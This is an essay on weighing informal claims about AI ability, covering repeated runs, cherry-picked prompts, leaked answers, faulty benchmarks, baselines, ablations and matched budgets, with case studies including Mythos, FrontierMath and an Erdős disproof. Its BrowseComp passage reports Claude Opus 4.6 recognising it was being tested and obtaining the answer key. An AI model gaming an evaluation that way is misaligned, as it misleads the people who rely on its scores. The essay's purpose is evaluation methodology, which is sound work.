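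They also give a rule for dividing a budget between new questions and repeated runs. The best number of runs per question is √((W/B) × (cost of a new question / cost of a run)). With their average variances, repeating questions becomes worthwhile once a new question costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Someone who needs a day to write a good question and can run the model for a few cents should run each question several times.

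Repeated runs of one question are not separate questions. If Model A solved 50 of 60 runs on six questions, an uncertainty interval calculated as if there were 60 questions would be much too narrow for a claim about the whole field. When Zhou and colleagues pooled their five runs this way, the intervals were only about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their 16-model leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

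Wang seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that averaging over runs can greatly improve a test, because Wang studies paired comparisons. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty, so most of the remaining variation is usually between runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much variation as the runs did. The balance also depends on settings. On another benchmark, the choice of questions contributed more than the runs did at low temperature.

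Whether to repeat runs or add questions depends on the claim. A test of whether a method beats the same model without it should run both conditions several times on every question. For a test of how well the system does across a field, the money should go to new questions first. Both tests need more questions if the method helps greatly with some kinds of question and makes results worse on others.

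A single run on a small mathematics benchmark can give a misleading score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Two of their benchmarks had 30 and 40 competition problems, so one extra correct answer raised the score by 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points.

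Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between random seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a range between good and bad runs, because chance alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points on 30 independent questions. Either way, a gain of a few points in one run of a 30-question benchmark is very weak evidence of improvement. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

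The researchers also retested several models whose developers had claimed gains from reinforcement learning, a kind of further training that rewards correct answers. On the 30-problem set, the improvements over one small base model were no larger than the variation between that model's own runs. Gains from training on worked examples held up better. All nine models were small and are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that gets some of 30 questions right by chance.

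### One success in 6,000 attempts

A rare success takes even more trials to interpret. In one forum discussion, a participant tested whether GPT-4o could multiply 382 by 4,837 without writing out its working. When the participant asked only for the number, the model failed all 4,000 times. The participant then tried a longer prompt that urged the model to work on the problem silently before replying, and it got the answer right once in 1,000 attempts.

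The participant ran the prompt 5,000 more times, and every answer was wrong. Without those runs, they could have announced that the prompt had unlocked an ability the model never otherwise showed.

If the true rate had been one in 1,000, the probability of 5,000 failures in a row would have been only 0.7%. The best estimate is now one in 6,000, and even that rate may not be due to the longer prompt. Across both conditions there was one success in 10,000 attempts, 6,000 of which used the longer prompt. If the prompt had no effect, there would still have been a 60% chance that the one success came from an attempt that used it.

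Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the chance of doing that by luck is close to zero. But a tester who relies on such problems will usually see only failures and learn little from them. Wang suggests getting more information from each hard question, as a good interviewer does, by looking at how the model solved it and whether it seems to have memorised the answer.

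### Choosing questions the model has failed

So far we have assumed that the author chose the questions fairly. Many informal reports instead begin when somebody asks a model a question, gets a wrong answer, then tries a special prompt and gets a right one. They collect a few more questions the model got wrong, try the prompt on those, and report how many the model now answers correctly.

A model can fail a question because of bad luck as well as difficulty, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat. So if someone selects questions that the model failed once, it will tend to do better on them next time, whatever the prompt. This is called regression to the mean.

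Suppose Model A has a 30% chance of solving each of six questions but fails all six on the first try, and the author uses 0 of 6 as the baseline. On a rerun with the original prompt, or any other that makes no difference, Model A has an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of solving at least one question. It will solve 1.8 on average, so a useless prompt will usually appear to help.

The sign test doesn't correct for selecting questions that the baseline failed, because the baseline can't win any of them. With 20 such questions instead of six, a useless prompt would win about six and lose none, which gives a p-value of 3.1%. The remedy is to discard the original failed runs and run the plain prompt again alongside the new one.

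Regression to the mean has limits as an explanation. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model will keep failing most questions it fails once, at least at low temperature. If its true success rate on each question were 30%, it would solve five or more of six questions on a rerun only 1.1% of the time. If the questions in the six-question report were chosen because the model had failed them earlier, regression to the mean would explain one or two of the successes much more easily than all five.

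### Trying many prompts and reporting the best

An author can also test many prompts and publish only the one that did best. Suppose none of 20 prompts has any effect, and Model A has a 20% chance of solving each question. With any given prompt, it will solve four or more of six questions only 1.7% of the time, but the chance that it will do so with at least one of the 20 is 29%. A reader who sees only the best result would think luck was a very unlikely explanation.

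A score of five out of six is harder to reach this way, unless the questions are also easier than the benchmark's. The table gives the chance that a model solves at least five of the six questions with a useless prompt, or with at least one of several useless prompts.

| True rate on the six questions | One prompt | 20 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 3% | 15% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 20% | 67% |
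| 50% | 11% | 90% | over 99.9% |

These figures hold only if all six questions are equally hard. If Model A can't answer two of them, it can't get five right with a useless prompt. But the table shows how two modest kinds of selection can combine. An author who happened to choose somewhat easier questions (30% instead of 20%) and tried 20 prompts would have a one-in-five chance of matching the report with a method that does nothing.

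An author who rewords a prompt after every disappointing run, and stops when the results look good, has made the same kind of selection, and may not remember trying 20 prompts. Readers can roughly correct for this only if the author reports how many prompts they tried. They can then multiply the probability for one prompt by that number, which turns 0.16% into 3.2% for 20 prompts.

It is better to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its results on another. Land's ARC-AGI-2 system still did well when tested this way, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored substantially lower on a newer edition of the 30-problem mathematics competition.

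### Finding the answer instead of working it out

A system can also get a question right because it has access to the answer. If the question and its solution were online before the model's developer collected its training data, the model may have memorised them. The statistics above can't rule this out, because they only account for luck.

With so few questions, one or two leaked questions can change the conclusion. Suppose Model A had memorised two of the five answers it got right. Without those questions, it solved three of four. The exact interval then runs from 19% to 99.4%, which no longer excludes the benchmark's 20%.

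Memorised answers needn't create a false difference between the method and the baseline, since both use the same model with the same memory. They mainly undermine the claim that the model can solve problems this hard. The best protection is to use unpublished questions, and the next best is to use questions that appeared after the model's training data ends. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives May 2025 as the end of the public web data used in training.

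Using recent questions doesn't stop a system from finding the answers if it can search the web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that search and read web pages before answering on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set, their main agent came across the correct answers to nearly a quarter of the questions while searching. With six questions drawn at random from a set like that, there would be an 82% chance that the agent could find at least one of the answers.

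Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores on whole benchmarks by at most 4%, partly because the agent could already answer many of the leaked questions it found. This estimate is approximate because it compares questions with and without leaks and assumes that both groups were equally hard. When the agent found the answer, though, it was right more than 95% of the time on most of the benchmarks.

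BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require difficult web searches. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, while answering two of the questions, Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably being tested, identified the benchmark and obtained its answer key.

Anthropic then improved the program it uses to look for such cases and corrected its published results. In the version of the test where several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together, the program flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the model still got eight right. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. When it did the same for Sonnet 4.6, another of its models, only five of 11 flagged answers were still right.

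When a system has looked up a leaked answer, rerunning the question with the leak blocked can show whether it could have found the answer properly. Losing three correct answers barely matters among 1,266 questions, but in the six-question report it would reduce five successes to two.

For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, Anthropic blocked a list of websites, had another model read every transcript for signs of a leaked answer, and checked the flagged ones by hand. Someone running a small experiment can take the same precautions, and one person can read all the transcripts for six questions in an afternoon. If Model A had web access during its hour on each question, the experimenter should publish the searches it made and the pages it opened, so readers can check whether any contained the answer.

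## Comparing with the right baseline

If the six questions were new and Model A had no web access, it must have worked out its five correct answers. But readers still don't know whether it needed the method to do so. The report's only other figure is Model A's benchmark score of 20%, and a published score is a poor baseline.

### Why a published score is not a baseline

A benchmark uses different questions from a small experiment, and its scores also depend on the prompt and the tools. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a Python tool and up to a million tokens per problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* prints the full prompt, which already advises the model to make a plan, think about different approaches and check its answer. Someone who gives the same model a similar problem in a chat window, with a special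 prompt, has changed the tools, the token budget and the wording all at once. If the special prompt mainly tells the model to plan and check, it repeats advice the model already had in the benchmark run.

Some benchmark questions are also faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short digest of Epoch AI's posts.

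So the published scores had understated how well models did on these problems, even without a clever prompt. Before June, someone who reread a model's "failures" could have found correct answers that the benchmark had marked wrong. If they had also been trying a new prompt, they might have attributed those answers to the prompt.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems and grades a model's code with tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it left out. The 59.4% applies only to this hard subset, but the 82 problems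 make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. For some problems, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Because bad tests can lower a published score on this benchmark and memorized answers can raise it, a reader can't tell which effect is larger.

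OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the benchmark's tests are too lenient and pass incomplete fixes. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks is 80.3%, which is higher than the estimated 70% of tasks that aren't broken, so models must be passing some of the broken ones.

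Running the same model without the method, on the same questions and with the same marking, cancels most of these problems. A mistake in the answer key affects both runs, and a memorised answer helps both. But if the author corrects the key while reading the method's answers, they have to re-mark the plain model's answers with the corrected key too.

### Four controls

A tester can use four controls, one of which is to run the same model without the method. Each control changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, including the budget.

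Suppose, for example, that the secret method in the six-question report is an expert persona, a Python tool and an instruction to check every answer. The full method solved five of the six questions. The last column shows invented results for the author's rerun of those questions.

| Control | What changes | Explanation it can rule out | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without the method | The whole method goes | Model A could already solve these questions | 1 of 6 |
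| Sham control | An equally long procedure of irrelevant advice replaces the method | Any long, elaborate procedure would have worked | 2 of 6 |
| One ingredient removed: the tool | Only the Python tool goes | The tool made no difference | 1 of 6 |
| One ingredient removed: the persona | Only the persona goes | The persona was unnecessary | 5 of 6 |
| An earlier model | An older model gets the full method | The older model would have done as well | 4 of 6 |

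These results would suggest that the method helped and that most of the improvement came from the tool. They wouldn't rule out the last two explanations in the table. The persona looks unnecessary, since Model A did just as well without it. An older model given the method did nearly as well as Model A. With only six questions, a difference of one isn't meaningful, but a fall from five correct answers to one when the tool is removed would justify a larger test.

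People who write informal reports often use the plain model as their only baseline, so they can credit any improvement to whichever part of the method they find most interesting.

### A sham control for encouragement

One popular theory is that models have hidden abilities but need encouragement to use them. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models often fail at hard tasks because they wrongly assume they can't do them. His main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a new result in cryptography. By his account, the people running it asked for a breakthrough, then told it every few hours to keep looking for something important, because it kept trying to give up.

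He also cites how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, handled the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and the model responded that writing them all out was impossible. Goedecke thinks it could have produced a thousand moves if it had tried. He advises reminding the model that you want the hard task done, refusing an easier substitute, and reassuring it that it is more capable than it thinks.

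This is plausible where a transcript shows that the model stopped early, since a model that doesn't try will always fail. But besides encouraging Mythos, each message gave it more working time, restated the task and ruled out easier problems. A sham control would send a neutral "continue" at the same intervals, with the same total working time. If that produced as many discoveries, the encouragement would be unnecessary, and automatic prompts sent on a timer would be enough.

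Goedecke describes an informal experiment that separates willingness from ability. He used a small Qwen model altered to remove its tendency to refuse. It would readily start the eight-disk puzzle, then fail about halfway through.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested tone more carefully in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025). They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". Each prompt is almost a sham control for the other, because they are about the same length and differ mainly in tone. The group ran every question 100 times with each prompt, or 19,800 runs per prompt and model.

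They then scored each question by three standards, which required a right answer in all 100 runs, at least 90, or at least 51. Across the whole test, GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the polite and the commanding prompt at any standard. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "please" at the 51-run standard but did no better at the other two.

On some individual questions, though, the wording had a large effect. "Please" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points over "I order you" on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. The group didn't adjust these figures for comparing 198 questions, but chance is unlikely to produce gaps that large over 100 runs.

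Someone who published only a few of these questions could make either wording look much better. "Please" led by an average of 37 points on the six questions that most favoured it, and the order led by an average of 46 points on the six that most favoured it. An author who tries a prompt on a few questions and reports only those where it did well can therefore show a large, repeatable gain from a prompt that has no effect overall.

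The choice of standard also mattered. When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction on how to format answers, GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 8.6 percentage points at the 100-run standard but only 1.5 points at the 51-run standard, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The instruction seems to have made answers more consistent without much changing how many questions the model usually got right.

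Later reports in the Wharton series use the same method of repeating questions to test tips, threats and personas. The politeness result counts against the idea that a kinder tone makes a model cleverer in general. It doesn't refute Goedecke, because a model can't give up halfway through a multiple-choice question, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini was a reasoning model. Testing his claim would require long tasks that models tend to abandon.

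### Removing one ingredient at a time

Researchers call this kind of test an ablation. A good example involves the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025. It is a small network of 27 million parameters, not a language model, and it learns to solve the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the ARC series. Sapient reported a score of 41% and credited the model's brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module works with a fast one that handles details. Posts about the model on X drew more than 4 million views.

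ARC Prize first ran the system on puzzles that aren't available online, where it scored 32%. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls this score impressive for such a small model, and the nine-point drop large but within normal variation. After confirming that the result was real, ARC Prize tried to find out what produced it.

When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size (the standard design behind language models) and kept everything else the same, the transformer came within about five points of the original system's score without any tuning. Most of the gain came from a loop that feeds the system's answer back in for revision, which the developers had said much less about. Allowing one revision instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass.

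Further ablations showed that the loop mattered mainly during training. A system trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both made only one pass at test time. ARC Prize also trained the system on only the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out the other 560 training puzzles. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from training on examples from the same puzzles used in the test.

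The developers' explanation had spread much further than the evidence justified. By January 2026, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treated the matter as settled, citing two ablation studies for the view that the split into two modules isn't the core factor. The two-module design also does more computing than a transformer of the same size, which could explain some of its small lead in ARC Prize's comparison. If so, the design matters even less.

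Ablations can mislead when two ingredients work only together. Phi-3.5-mini, the small Microsoft model that Yaron and colleagues tested, improved greatly only when it had both the prompt and the further training. Removing either one would have eliminated most of the gain, so a researcher who removed only one could have credited it with nearly all of the improvement.

The same test is easy to run on a prompt. If someone believes that a model improves because the prompt makes it criticise its own method, they can delete the paragraph that asks for this criticism and run the questions again.

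### Weaker models and a showcased software flaw

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organisations, and reported that the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic highlighted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which it said Mythos had found and exploited without human help.

Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), replied that eight out of eight smaller models had detected the same flaw. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort concluded that the advantage in this field lies in the system around the model. AISLE, the company he founded, has an obvious interest in that conclusion because its own system finds and repairs software flaws using models from several developers. However, Fort also published the full transcripts.

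Comparison with weaker models is the right kind of control for a claim that only a new model can do something, but it works only if the weaker models get the same task. Here they didn't. Mythos had to find the function that contained the flaw before assessing it. Fort's team gave the weaker models just that function, told them where its input came from, and asked them to assess it for security problems in a single request without tools.

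Fort openly describes the tests as narrow probes and says they don't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own. He acknowledges that the models received the faulty code directly, often with hints, so their results are an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He also notes that they had no tools and couldn't run code, which may have held them back. He accepts that Mythos is almost certainly very capable.

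The first version of the post also had no negative control for this flaw. Chase Brower pointed out on X that the smallest of the eight models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired code. Fort called this "a very fair test" and, on 9 April, added results for seven of the models on both the flawed and the repaired function, with up to three runs of each.

| Model | Reported a flaw in the faulty code | Reported a flaw in the repaired code |
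|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 20 of 20 | 13 of 19 |

On the repaired code, the models raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs. Four of them reported a flaw in every run on both versions, though Gemma 4 31B had only one run on the repaired code. When a model always reports a flaw, its report alone is no evidence that the code has one. Their answers on the original code went further and described the real fault largely correctly. But on the repaired code, most models invented a technical argument for a fault that wasn't there.

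In a program with 1,000 functions, ten of them faulty, the same false-alarm rate would lead the models to report about 680 harmless functions along with all ten faulty ones. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks very similar to a faulty one. Even so, the false alarms make "eight out of eight" a much less impressive result.

GPT-OSS-120b gave the correct answer in all six runs. But Fort's original post included another test, a short piece of harmless code that looks dangerous. GPT-OSS-120b called that code critical, while several models that failed on the repaired function correctly judged it harmless. One negative control can't show that a model will generally avoid flagging harmless code.

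Fort concedes that his prompts probably led the models to look for flaws. He argues that the false alarms support his main point, because a good system around the model would filter them out. That may be true, but it is a different claim from the headline, and supporting it would require testing such a system and counting its false alarms.

### Whole files and single functions

Semgrep, another code-security company, published its own test, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), on 17 April. It covers the FreeBSD flaw and a second flaw featured in the Mythos announcement, in the operating system OpenBSD. Semgrep tested three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open ones (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). It gave each model the whole file that contained the flaw eight times and the single function eight times, with a plain request to find the vulnerability.

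When given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in two of 40 runs for FreeBSD and one of 40 for OpenBSD. In another 18 runs they mentioned it but put something else first.

The models did much better when given the single function. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each identified part of the mechanism in all eight runs. Gemini flagged the function every time but didn't explain the mechanism, which is weak evidence that it found the flaw, because there was only one function to flag. On OpenBSD, only four of the 40 answers mentioned all three parts of the flaw, and one of those four concluded that the code was safe.

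This comparison is better controlled than AISLE's, because the same models got the same sort of request and only the amount of code changed. It suggests that picking out the right function is a large part of finding the flaw. Semgrep also criticises AISLE's prompts, which it says described how the flaw worked and not just what kind of flaw it was. Fort himself says the prompts included "contextual hints".

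Semgrep's headline overstates its results by claiming that none of the five models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". By Semgrep's own account, all three leading models identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw once they saw the function. Its figures for DeepSeek R1 also conflict. The text counts five misses and three empty replies on that function, but the list of runs credits the model with the right function in four of eight. Semgrep reports no runs on repaired code, so its single-function results have the same gap as AISLE's first version.

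Neither company ran the comparison that would show how much Mythos itself contributed. According to Fort, Anthropic's scaffold ranked the files by how exposed they were to attack, let the model test its guesses by running the software, and then checked the findings. Semgrep describes a plain request about one file, without these steps. The right baseline would be an earlier model, such as Opus 4.6, searching the same code in Anthropic's scaffold with the same budget. If it found the flaw about as often as Mythos, Fort would be right that the system matters more than the model. If it rarely found the flaw, the small models' success on a function chosen for them would be weak evidence that they can find such flaws.

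### An old conjecture and a missing control

The same dispute arose over mathematics a month later. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that an unreleased model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, which is faster growth than the conjecture allows.

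OpenAI says that the model is general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proofs, and that it solved the problem while being evaluated on a collection of Erdős problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) state in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

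The claim that this system solved this problem is well supported, but many people also concluded that the new model marked a step up in ability. Erik Hoel disputes that conclusion in *But Dumbo could already fly?* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026), arguing that nobody can show a step up without showing that earlier models would have failed. OpenAI may have succeeded because it searched through many open problems until it found one its model could solve, because this problem was unusually easy for a machine, or because it had become slightly better at eliciting what its models could already do.

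As an example, Hoel cites the mathematician Xiao Ma, who reportedly got GPT-5.5 Pro, a model already on sale, to produce the same disproof. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one. Hoel read the transcript and calls these hints minimal. He compares the new model to Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who discovers that he can fly without his magic feather, because after all that training the model no longer needs to be told that the problem has a solution.

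Hoel is right about the missing control, but the reproduction only partly supports him because Ma's hint helped more than it appears to. According to Alon and colleagues, perhaps most experts believed the conjecture was true, so someone working without help could easily have tried only to prove it. Someone told that a disproof exists knows to look for one and knows that the search can succeed. The unreleased model had to arrive at that direction by itself. An excerpt from its reasoning identifies a known complication as a possible source of counterexamples, then continues, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Number fields, which extend the ordinary rational numbers, became the basis of the proof.

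Ma's choice of which idea to expand could have been another hint. If he already knew that the published proof used number fields, he supplied part of the discovery. Web access also matters because the proof was online by then, and Hoel doesn't mention whether the model could search. He also doesn't give the number of attempts, though he criticizes OpenAI for the same omission. OpenAI's prompts and failed runs are unknown too.

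If the model had no access to the published proof, the reproduction shows that GPT-5.5 Pro could construct the argument when directed toward a disproof. This gives good reason to doubt that the construction itself was beyond earlier models. The reproduction doesn't show that GPT-5.5 Pro would have found the disproof in April, when nobody knew there was one.

Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's work on reasoning, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. A single success from each model can't test this claim about success rates, because one model might find the proof in half its attempts and the other in one of a thousand. OpenAI says that after checking the first proof, it measured how often its models solved this problem with varying amounts of computing. This is better evidence than an isolated success, but it covers only one problem, chosen because a model had already solved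 it.

Hoel sees the same pattern in the Mythos announcement, and says that existing models could reproduce its flagship find "by just rigorously trawling the search space". The tests by AISLE and Semgrep don't support that. The models AISLE tested didn't have to search, because Fort's team gave them the function, and the models Semgrep tested mostly failed even with only a single file to search.

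A fair control for the Erdős result would give GPT-5.5 Pro all the problems that OpenAI used, with the original prompt, the same number of attempts and no web access. A second run could add Ma's hint to measure how much it helps. The experiment would also need a negative control. The tester could tell the model that a disproof is known for a conjecture that mathematicians have proved, and see whether it objects or produces a confident disproof anyway. If it produces the disproof, Hoel's proposal to automate the hint across open problems would yield many false proofs for each real one, and someone would have to check them all.

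## Matching time, attempts and help

Rerunning Model A on the six questions without the method isn't a fair test if the model gets one quick reply per question without the method and an hour with it. Readers can't check whether the budgets matched unless the author reports them.

### What a budget contains

The mathematician Terence Tao has suggested stating claims about AI ability by filling in a template. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists the blanks as the task, the field, the tools, the cost, the human supervision and the standard of success. Tools, cost and supervision make up the budget, and an author can leave out parts of each without writing anything false.

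| Part of the budget | How it can go missing from a write-up |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The author restarts the chat after a bad answer and describes only the last chat |
| Tokens | The interface hides the model's reasoning, or several copies work at once and the author shows one |
| Time | "One hour" could mean one copy for an hour or fifty copies for an hour each |
| Money | A flat monthly subscription hides the cost of each answer |
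| Tools | The author prints the prompt but doesn't mention that web search was on |
| Human help | The author rewords the question, suggests an approach or picks which answer to show |

Human help is the easiest part to overlook because it can be very small. If an author asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, that follow-up reveals that the answer was wrong. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random and never repeats a guess will then reach the right option within four replies.

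### What ten retries can do

Retries are powerful even if the author gives no hints. Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a question. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

Best of k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If Model A has a 20% chance of solving a question on each attempt, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If one success is enough, the question counts as solved 89% of the time. The chance of solving at least five of six such questions is 6 × 0.893⁵ × 0.107 + 0.893⁶, or 87%.

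| Attempts per question | Chance of solving one question | Chance of solving at least five of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 36% |
| 10 | 89% | 87% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.8% |

Model A had an hour, which is enough time for ten six-minute attempts. So undisclosed retries alone could produce the six-question report, even if the method does nothing.

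This can happen even when the author is honest. Someone who restarts the chat whenever the model seems to be on the wrong track, and stops at the first right answer, will use about 4.5 attempts per question on average. That is 27 attempts for six questions, and the author may remember only the six chats they kept.

Retrying each question separately also inflates a score much more than trying many prompts on the whole set. If a model's true success rate is 20%, an author who tests 20 useless prompts and reports the best has only a 3% chance of getting five of six questions right. With 20 attempts at each question, that score is almost certain, because the correct answers can come from different attempts.

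### When retries don't help

The formula gives such high figures partly because it assumes that the model has some chance of solving every question. If Model A always solves one question in five and never solves the others, its score will stay at 20% however often the author retries. If it has a 40% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, ten attempts will raise its average to about 50%. Zhou and colleagues found that models usually got the same result in all five runs of a programming problem, so retrying often raises scores less than the formula suggests.

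An experiment on unsolved mathematics shows how uneven the chances can be. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours.

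A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance and reported the result on every one. Their design responds to a complaint in Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much human help and computing they used.

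They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The five solutions took over $220,000 of computing across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. A careless writer could have truthfully reported only that Astra solved five important open problems, one of them for $47. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the results in separate tables and says that Astra's score is still 3%.

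Astra made two to five complete attempts at 56 of the 63 problems it never solved, for a total of 172. Adding the attempts in the table gives 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7%. Those successes came from only five problems. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance of success, they would have been spread over about a dozen. Of the five, retries mattered only for problems 1, 548 and 571, because Astra solved 74 and 126 on every attempt.

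The 172 failures are compatible with an average success rate of one or two in a hundred, so they don't prove that the other problems were impossible. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the solutions to a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Epoch AI doesn't count outside solutions toward any model's score.

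### Who recognises the right answer?

Best of k also depends on someone being able to tell which attempt succeeded. In the Erdős experiment, a program that checks Lean proofs did this, so even one success in three attempts was a real solution. In the six-question report, the author may have had an answer key. A user with a question nobody has answered has neither a proof checker nor an answer key, so ten answers may be of little use to them even if one is probably right.

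Majority voting, which researchers also call self-consistency, needs no such person. The tester runs the model several times and submits the most common final answer. How well that works depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose again that Model A makes ten attempts with a 20% chance each:

- If someone can recognise the right answer, the system succeeds 89% of the time.
- If it uses a vote and every wrong answer is different, the right one wins whenever it appears at least twice, which is 62% of the time.
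- If it uses a vote and all the wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, the right one wins only about 2% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties.

In the last case, voting is much worse than taking a single answer. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a simple vote would have done slightly worse than Land's judge models, which also failed to pick some right answers among the candidates. An author who reports several attempts should therefore say how they chose the final answer and use the same rule for the baseline.

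### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

Tokens are usually the best measure for comparing a model with itself under two conditions, because each output token takes roughly the same amount of computing in both. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), for example, describes a test that limits each run to a million output tokens and gives each problem four runs. Tokens work less well for comparing different models, because a large model does more computing per token than a small one, and two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A token limit also leaves out the computing used to run tools.

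Cost can combine different models, tools and human work in one figure, and it's what most users care about. But prices change, and companies set them for commercial reasons. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran their test, so they metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572.

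They corrected this afterwards by recalculating every cost and counting only solutions that cost $300 or less. That removed problem 1, which Astra had disproved for $405. The correction was imperfect because Astra was shown its remaining budget while it worked. When it had actually spent $300, the display showed about $160 spent and $140 left, so it may have paced its work differently with the right figure.

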